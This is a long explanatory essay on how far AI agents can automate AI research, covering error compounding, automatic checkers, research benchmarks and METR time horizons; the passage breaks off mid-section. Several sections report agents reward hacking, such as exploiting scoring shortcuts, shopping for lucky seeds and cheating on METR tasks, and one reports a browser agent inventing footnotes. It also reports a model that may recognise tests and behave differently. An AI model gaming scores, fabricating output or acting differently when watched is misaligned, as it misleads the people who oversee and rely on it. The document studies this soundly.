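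In the first task, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to rebuild the website for an economic model with over forty adjustable parameters, using the academic paper and the original site. It quickly produced a working website, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and it lacked some features, such as comparing two sets of parameters. The researcher guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days for the task.

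Claude Opus 4.5 then had to write an article about the results of a forecasting survey. The first draft left out some of the survey's questions, had no graphs, and made claims without justification. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the article had graphs and links but also new mistakes. The researcher decided that starting from scratch would be easier.

The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter and the institute's website, which takes a person about two hours of dull copying. Claude had trouble even copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with the made-up footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

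This case could support Erdil and Barnett's view, since the researcher's week included ordinary office work and AI did that part worst. However, the researcher wasn't training models. If a frontier laboratory's agents can't move footnotes, someone else can move them without delaying the next model. To show that a weakness will hold up AI research, one has to find a task in a researcher's week that AI can't do and that progress depends on.

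The rebuilt website is more worrying, because an agent that gets a complicated simulation to run, but with wrong numbers, could do a lot of damage in a laboratory, where people would use those numbers to decide what to train next. All three attempts are about eight months old, and their models are several releases behind those in the latest freelance tests. The researcher gave even odds that AI would manage the website by about the end of 2027, the newsletter by mid-2028 and the article by around the start of 2029.

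### Whether the engineering is enough

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, grants that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but argues in his May 2026 essay that it may not need to. He says AI mostly advances when people make part of a working system bigger, fix what breaks, and make it bigger again. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, appear only occasionally. Much of the remaining research consists of rerunning old experiments with different settings, which AI can also choose. An uncreative AI could therefore still improve AI, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

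All eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to drive the automation of AI research over the following five years. They disagreed mainly about when. Engineering was a core part of their own work even after they became senior enough to plan and manage projects.

AI has since become much better at this kind of work. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. In PostTrainBench, a harder test, an agent gets a small model that has had only its basic training and has to improve the model's scores with further training. Clark reports that the best agents reached 25% to 28% in April, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

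Neither test requires the agent to decide what is worth studying. Clark thinks this ability matters less than people suppose, but he has to make several assumptions to conclude that good engineering leads to steady progress.

He has to assume that making systems bigger will keep working, and that somebody will supply the computing power, which engineers can't produce by writing code. He also has to assume that trying many settings can replace knowing which ones to try. That's plausible when each trial needs little computing power, since an agent can run two hundred small variations overnight and keep the best. But when one trial occupies a large cluster for months, running two hundred isn't feasible, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

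His argument also depends on engineering being separable from research. Some of Owen's interviewees thought researchers might have to stay closely familiar with the details of their code. A researcher fixing a bug, for example, might notice that the model learns unusually fast from one kind of data, which could lead to the next project. If an agent fixed the bug instead and reported only that the program now runs, nobody would think of that project.

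Finally, the engineering must not require too many of the abilities on Erdil and Barnett's list. Denain, Kwon and Ho mention coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success, and much of that is engineering. One of Owen's interviewees said the hardest bugs were those that produce wrong results without an error message, and that an AI able to find them would be "infinitely more useful". Two years later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading companies delegate core research tasks to AI, and that some of them delegate all their coding. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

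The assumptions about engineering and settings look fairly reasonable for small experiments but weaker for the largest training runs. Clark says it isn't clear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. Yet he puts the chance that AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. The engineering argument doesn't support that estimate on its own, because AI would also have to take over the decisions that people make now, including noticing and reversing bad ones.

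A little evidence on those decisions comes from Anthropic, which took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a good next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test as picking a better step than the researcher did, but describes the score as matching the researcher's judgement, which would be a smaller achievement. Claude improved quickly on either reading. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already set the goal.

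### Most of the tasks or the whole job

The two sides are often talking about different outcomes. Erdil and Barnett mean AI that can do everything a researcher does. Clark's engineering argument, as opposed to his forecast, is about AI that does most of it. AI could quite possibly do most research tasks soon and still not replace researchers for a long time.

AI can be much more likely to manage one of a job's tasks than all of them. In the Epoch AI forecasts, the researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the website by the end of 2026, 5% at the article and 10% at the newsletter. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that AI would manage at least one would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 23%, and the chance that it would manage all three would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. They aren't independent, because a better model would help with all of them, but the chance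 of all three still couldn't be higher than the 5% chance for the article alone. A whole job has far more than three tasks, and AI can't replace the person until it can do all of them.

A job also changes as parts of it are automated. The same researcher prepares interviews for a podcast, mainly by writing questions in advance. If Claude could write better questions, the hard part of the job would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. A forecast that treated the job as only writing questions would therefore predict its automation too early. The same could happen at an AI lab if agents took over all the coding and researchers spent their days working out which of the agents' results to trust.

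Some tasks may also disappear. Denain, Kwon and Ho point out that a memo summarising the main results is useful to human colleagues, but AI systems might have other ways to share findings. A laboratory run mostly by AI wouldn't need systems that can do everything a human researcher does. This supports Clark's view more than Erdil and Barnett's, because coordinating with people is one of the abilities that make the human job so broad.

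Reports that AI does a certain percentage of research can therefore overstate or understate its role, because the percentage depends on how finely someone divides the work. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and they divided tasks that call for "taste" especially finely. Splitting one unautomated decision into four lowers the automated share of tasks, even though AI is no less capable than before.

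The average also doesn't show where the automated work is. In a laboratory with four equally large projects, AI might lead a quarter of the work in each, or all of the work in one and none in the others. The laboratory would report 25% in both cases, but in the second, people on one project would only supervise. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish levels of automation for each kind of task and to flag every line of research that AI leads entirely. Anthropic has published only overall shares, while OpenAI gives success rates for each category of task but no levels of automation.

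*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes the change so far as a selective redistribution of scientific labour. To do research from beginning to end, an AI system would also have to come up with problems, check its own results and abandon weak directions, without routine human checks. Automating more of the tasks around those decisions doesn't necessarily bring end-to-end research any closer.

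Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. Partial automation seems to be arriving in the opposite order. Anthropic's researchers hand over large parts of nearly all their work to AI, while well under half of the respondents to McKinsey's survey reported that AI had any effect on earnings. Erdil and Barnett's prediction could still be right, because AI has fully taken over neither research nor most office jobs. But the difference in partial automation means that a company's poor results with AI are a bad guide to how much of a researcher's work AI can already do.

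The forecast in the previous section was about AI doing most AI research. The argument from breadth gives only modest support to the lower probability of 0.3 for that forecast. It would give much more support if the forecast were about a laboratory no longer needing its researchers.

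## Unreliable output and automatic checking

The furniture maker's clerk has to read every booking because the agent sometimes gets one wrong. A laboratory that uses the same model gets the same kind of mistakes. How much harm they do depends on how many steps in a row have to be right and on whether anything catches the wrong ones in time.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, the mistakes are independent, and any one of them ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. An agent can therefore seem almost perfect to someone watching it work and still fail at most long tasks.

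If a checker, such as a set of software tests, catches 90% of the mistakes and never rejects a correct step, the agent can redo each step until it passes. Only about one step in a thousand then contains an undetected mistake, which raises the chance of getting through all 100 steps to about 90%.

| Steps in the task | No checker | Checker catches a third of mistakes | Checker catches 90% of mistakes |
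|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 51% | 90% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 3% | 60% |

Real checkers can do much worse than 90%. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the bugs were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer may do better on ordinary mistakes.

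The calculation is crude in other ways. Agents often notice their own mistakes and redo the step, so the column without a checker is too pessimistic. But redoing a step only helps if the result can change. An agent that has misunderstood a supplier's freight terms will probably misunderstand them again.

Software comes with many checks that nobody had to design. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Most of Claude's guesses were presumably wrong, but it could test each one quickly because a job either crashed or kept running, whereas a wrong guess about an invoice can go unnoticed until an audit.

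### One good idea is enough

Researchers can also tolerate errors because they often need only one attempt to succeed. If each idea has probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, trying 60 ideas gives a 95% chance of at least one success. About 57 of the 60 will fail, but the failures use only computing time, and the laboratory keeps the best idea.

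An accounts department can't work like this, because nearly every attempt at bookkeeping or payroll has to be good. If booking an invoice takes ten steps, an agent with a 1% error rate per step gets nearly 100 of every 1,000 invoices wrong, and the furniture maker has to pay all 1,000 suppliers the right amount. Some other company work is more like research. A marketing department can try 60 versions of an advertisement and keep the one that sells the most chairs.

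Agents make it practical to try many ideas. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that agents set up by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, ran 700 experiments in two days. If each experiment independently had a 1 in 200 chance of success, that many would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

But the tries have to differ, because many variations on one poor idea are not much better than a single try. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine agents work in parallel on an AI safety problem. When the agents chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few approaches. When each agent was given a different starting direction, the team kept exploring different approaches, improved faster and ended with a better result.

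Bugs also make search less efficient, because an agent may throw away a good idea after implementing it badly. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, in which Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. If bugs ruin half of all good ideas, a success rate of 5% per try falls to 2.5%, and the agent needs about 120 tries instead of 60 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

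### When the checker accepts bad work

Keeping the best attempt only works if the checker can identify it. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work. The checker accepts all 50, but it also accepts 5% of the 950 that don't work, which is about 48. Nearly half of the accepted ideas don't work, even though the checker rejected 95% of the bad ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 ideas work, about five in six of the accepted ones don't. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, since most people who test positive may be healthy.

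Retesting can catch bad ideas that passed by luck. A second, independent test of the same quality would remove all but two or three of the 48 bad ideas, so fewer than 5% of the accepted ideas would be worthless.

Prime Intellect's contest uses repetition in this way. A number called the "seed" fixes the random choices made in training, so the same recipe gives slightly different results with different seeds. To claim a record, an agent has to train the model with eight seeds, and the average result must beat the target by a margin. A recipe would pass this test by luck alone only about once in a thousand tries.

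Repeating a test doesn't help when a bad idea passes because of a loophole in the score, since it will pass every time. An agent that tries thousands of ideas and keeps whatever scores best will eventually try one that uses the loophole, and keep it. So a checker that seems good enough for work done in good faith may be too weak for a long search.

### Training a model on the score

The laboratory can also use a score to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It requires many tasks and a program that marks the answers.

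For example, a model might attempt one coding task eight times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ. A program tests each attempt and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training method then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make what it wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely.

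The laboratory repeats this with many other tasks. The model gradually learns habits that help it pass, such as running its code before handing it in, without anyone demonstrating them. In this version of the method, the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because no attempt is better than the average. The laboratory therefore needs tasks that the model passes on some attempts and fails on others, and it needs harder ones as the model improves.

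Coding suits this method very well. A computer can run a program in seconds and then reset everything, and much existing software already has tests. Training a model takes longer but also produces a numerical score. In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) suggested using contests like Prime Intellect's to train models, with a reward for beating the last record.

The furniture maker can't have an agent book the same invoice eight times and wait for an auditor to grade each attempt. Someone could build a simulated accounts department in which the right answers are known, but it would contain only the rules its designers had thought of, and those probably wouldn't include this supplier's special freight arrangement.

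So models get far more practice at the kind of work laboratories do than at the kind furniture makers do. That is a reason to expect them to be better at laboratory work, even apart from laboratories' ability to catch more of their mistakes. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, similarly argues that this kind of training suits research that makes models more capable much better than research that makes them safe, because capability is easier to score.

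### Results on research tasks with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same code is more informative.

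In the public NanoGPT contest, competitors try to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed quality of prediction as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. In 2025, researchers were still testing whether AI agents could reproduce records that people had already set. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the previous record's code and, in some versions, hints about the improvement.

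A year later, agents were setting records themselves. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a version of the contest in which only the number of training steps counts. Competitors may change little besides the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model during training. In two weeks, agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips. The best run needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

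For its later and larger test, Prime Intellect cut off internet access so that agents couldn't copy other competitors. It made 153 runs with 18 models, all starting from the same recipe, which needed 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reducing this to 2,726 steps. By then somebody had claimed a record of 2,600 steps in the public contest, which no agent reached.

None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same good ideas, and they differed mostly in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models rejected a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, while stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Reliability therefore matters even in a search that can tolerate most attempts failing.

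Wen and colleagues' agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, with mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from these labels without copying the mistakes. It is a small-scale version of people trying to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

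The ceiling is the score the strong model would get if it trained on correct labels. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached that ceiling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

PostTrainBench, the further-training test that Clark cites, scores performance on question-answering tests after a fixed amount of time, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The agents can choose the training data and the method, but not the tests.

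| Task | Best AI result | Human comparison | Budget for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code (Anthropic) | About 52 times as fast | About 4 times as fast, after four to eight hours | Not stated in Anthropic's essay |
| NanoGPT, fewest training steps (Prime Intellect) | 2,726 | 2,600 | 8.7 days on eight H200 chips |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.23, after seven days | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 |
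| PostTrainBench (Clark) | 25% to 28% in April | 51% | A fixed time limit |

AI beat one or two people working for hours or days, but lost to the best work of a whole community or of professional teams. The human comparison therefore matters as much as the AI's score. An engineer who achieves a fourfold speed-up in a working day might get much further in a month. Wen and colleagues' agents had far more working time than the two researchers and were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. But Anthropic puts the cost of an agent at $22 an hour, so a laboratory can afford to give agents more time than people.

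The latest example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used public tests for ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents invented training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety tests at once while largely keeping its general abilities. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

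These results are strong evidence that unreliable models can do useful research, but in all five cases people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as success.

### Cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer of the score didn't intend. It is the loophole problem again, except that the agent may be looking for loopholes.

Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make their tests resistant to it. For example, they made correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty, so that agents couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. But the agents found other shortcuts. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. In coding, they worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which groups contained more correct programs. Either trick raises the score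 without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher.

The agents also tried one random seed after another and kept the one that happened to score best. Limiting how often they could submit their work reduced the cheating only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Wen and colleagues therefore used mathematics and coding only to test whether ideas from the main task worked elsewhere. Of the two ideas they tested, one worked on both and the other failed on coding.

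Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. When METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure must come from counting those attempts as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Anthropic estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months, so the choice of counting rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also doubtful because METR had already described 16 hours as close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

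Counting every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure may underestimate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. But a laboratory can't use a faked result and has to spend time finding out that it is fake. The lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, therefore seems more relevant for predicting how much work a laboratory can safely hand over.

Better rules can reduce cheating. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. In the later contest, agents couldn't change the seeds or the program that checked their claims, and a separate AI monitor inspected every run each hour. After hundreds of reports without any cheating, Prime Intellect switched the monitor off. But it knew which rules to write because earlier agents had broken the old ones, and a laboratory starting on a new kind of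 task lacks that experience.

Another protection is to use two scores. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another. The agent being rewritten sees a public score while it works. The system decides whether to keep the new version using a second score from different data, which that agent never sees and so can't optimize for directly. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

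Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on tasks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the original agent hacked 55% of the cases and the final version 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. There were only 38 cases, so the final version hacked about three fewer than the human-built agent. The measure also counts speedups that an agent honestly expected to last, so it doesn't show how much of the hacking was deliberate.

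Even with two scores, a useless rewrite can get a good hidden score by luck. It then becomes the starting point for every later rewrite, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake can derail the rest of the search. A false improvement to an agent affects everything the agent does afterwards, unlike a duplicate invoice payment, which loses a company money only once.

### Quiet bugs and small models

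Some failures involve no cheating. If a bug makes a bad idea look good, people will probably find the bug eventually because they try to use the idea. But when a bug makes a good idea look bad, as Grok 4.5's did, the agent drops the idea and nobody has a reason to look at it again. These losses don't appear in the list of successful ideas. METR makes a similar point about the NanoGPT records, which contain only the attempts that worked. A laboratory's agents could therefore keep producing improvements and still miss many of the best ones.

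The size of the model is a more serious problem. Searching requires trials that take little compute, and therefore small models, but a laboratory wants to improve its largest ones. METR notes that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may be very different from what matters for one with over 100 billion, which is about 800 times as large.

Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the performance gap in the original experiment, but it raised the larger model's score by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to get the necessary information out of the larger model, so the idea may still have some value. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with.

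Chen and colleagues' success with a model 4.5 times as large shows that improvements found on a small model don't always disappear on a larger one, but the difference in size between a contest model and a frontier model is much greater. One of Owen's interviewees also mentioned methods that work only on large models, and a search on small models would reject these.

Automatic scores make AI research easier to automate than bookkeeping, but they usually measure performance on a smaller version of the real problem, and good results there may not carry over to the full one. A furniture maker's bookkeeping doesn't have this difficulty, because an agent that can book a hundred invoices correctly can probably book the next thousand of the same kind.

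### Can agents build their own tests?

Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in AI safety research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests. If agents could design the tests too, people would have much less to do.

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine agents could build a cheap test that ranks AI models in the same order as expensive, established tests do. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trying out questions on models. It had to submit at least 100 questions and a program to mark the answers. The researchers then gave these questions to 13 models and compared the results with those from 14 established tests of coding, office work and reasoning. The agents had seen scores for only four of the models, on only six of the tests.

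The main measure was how often the new test ranked two models in the same order as an established test. Guessing would give 50%, and the highest possible result was about 91% because the established tests rank some models differently from each other. The best agent, which used Grok 4.7, reached 75%.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew 120 questions at random from public sources, with a fixed number from each, and got 68%. Four of the eight agents that completed the task beat this simple method at ordering the same models, so the method did about as well as the typical agent. The ninth agent's test was so expensive that it used up the budget before all the models had taken it.

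The agents found and fixed some faults. One corrected wrong answers in its own questions, and another added harder coding problems when models got nearly everything right. But some of the tests cut models off before they had finished answering. DeepSeek's agent revised its coding questions, but nearly all the models could answer the new ones, so the questions couldn't show which model was better. In the winning test, six of the 20 questions about office work carried almost all the weight. The agent had adjusted the weights to reproduce the scores it could see, but equal weights would have better matched the established scores in coding and office work.

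As a rough illustration, suppose a test used in a search correctly judges 75% of the good ideas and 75% of the bad ones. If 50 of 1,000 ideas are good, it would accept about 38 good ideas and 238 bad ones, so 86% of the accepted ideas would be bad. A real search might do worse, because the 13 models differ a lot in ability, while two successive versions of a training recipe may be almost equally good and much harder to rank.

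On the other hand, three hours and $200 is very little for designing a good test, and each agent had only one attempt. A laboratory could spend far more. *EvalResearchBench* still shows that agents can't yet be trusted to supply the checks that the arithmetic at the beginning depends on. It also tests an easier skill than the one laboratories need most, because the agents had established tests to imitate. For a new ability or a new danger, someone first has to decide what a good result would look like.

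### Work without a reliable score

*AutoResearch AI* finds that automation has advanced fastest in the computational and formal sciences, where a computer can rerun the work and check it easily. Automation has been slower in wet-lab biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, where experiments can take a long time, evidence comes in many forms, and a mistake may harm a patient. Much of AI research resembles the faster fields, since its experiments run on computers.

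AI safety research is partly an exception. Lermen points out that properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are difficult to define, let alone score. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. He cites measurements of internal activity in Anthropic's Mythos model, which indicated that it recognised a test in 29% of cases, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%.

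Chen and colleagues' results weaken Lermen's argument somewhat, because their agents made progress on ten safety problems for which tests already existed. They also checked the agents' best methods with longer, more varied conversations, which gives some protection against methods that only fit the tests. But a model that had only learned to recognise tests could do well in those conversations too. Lermen also thinks a model can't fake high capability, but the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Wen and colleagues' agents counts against that.

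Even research that only aims to make models more capable includes decisions that no program can score. A program can measure whether a change made training faster, but it can't determine whether the laboratory should spend the next three months on speed or on something else. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't find worthwhile hypotheses, or recognise that a whole approach has failed, by repeatedly improving a number. They had experts grade the papers that agents produced on two such open-ended questions, and the experts rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

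## Long projects without a fixed score

The agents that produced the two rejected papers worked for days. A project that long places demands on an agent that a one-hour task doesn't, whether the goal is a research paper or a profitable shop.

### Why long projects are hard for agents

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Over several days, an agent produces far more text than fits, including commands, results, error messages and its own notes. When the window fills up, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary that leaves some things out. A summary written on the third day, while the agent is repairing a crashed job, might omit a page limit from the first hour because it looks unimportant. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the limit, the chance that it survives ten summaries is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The scaffold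 can instead store the rules in a file that the agent rereads, but the agent still has to act on what it reads.

Agents also have a poor sense of time and money. A model has no internal clock, so an agent has to run a command to find out how much time has passed. Even then, it may not know what it can do in the time left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge this because they learned from people, who work much more slowly. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

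Knowing when to give up on an idea is even harder. The agent that speeds up a training run gets two numbers after every attempt, but in an open-ended project, a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too weak to show anything. Suppose an agent gives an idea a 50% chance of being right, and no experiment would detect an effect if the idea is wrong. If the idea is right, a good experiment would detect the effect 90% of the time, and a small, hasty one might detect it only 20% of the time. If the good experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to about 9%. If the hasty one finds nothing, the chance is still 44%. An agent that gives up after either result will discard good ideas within hours.

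METR noticed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single one. That was one reason METR measured AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

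P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human needs, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which the formula gives 0.8.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand agents could split them. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

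Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in early October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
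| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. Errors that add up over time would explain part of the gap. If an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. Mythos Preview would then have an 80% horizon of about 5.6 hours, but the figure in the table is 3.1 hours.

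The rest of the gap is probably because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would help with the mixed third, but not with the tasks it always failed.

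Handing over work without checking it requires much more than 80% reliability. Roughly extrapolating Mythos Preview's curve to 99% gives a horizon of only about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one, most of them very short.

At the other end, METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon therefore depends on a few long tasks and on the shape of the curve fitted to the shorter ones, so its interval is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cheating also makes long horizons harder to measure. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert, and it could give no firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

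The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is about 129 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose by 55% when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January.

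However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

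For research, the main weakness of the measure is that its tasks are tidy. The agent gets clear instructions and a clear criterion for success, and the human it is compared with is as new to the problem as a freelancer on the first day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work inside AI companies is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google.

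METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still improving exponentially at some things but are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one new task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

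### Six days on an unpublished question

An expert needs a lot of time to judge an open-ended project as a whole. Researchers have tried submitting AI-written papers to scientific conferences for the reviewers there to judge, but these reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

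Kirgis and colleagues therefore invented the shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's work. The agent can't have seen the answer in its training data or find it online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a UK AI Security Institute paper, was whether a language model's character traits can be treated as directions in its internal numbers, so that someone could measure, combine and adjust them. The second, from a paper led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was how to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models get worse without warning when new data differ from the old, and the alarm should go off only when accuracy falls.

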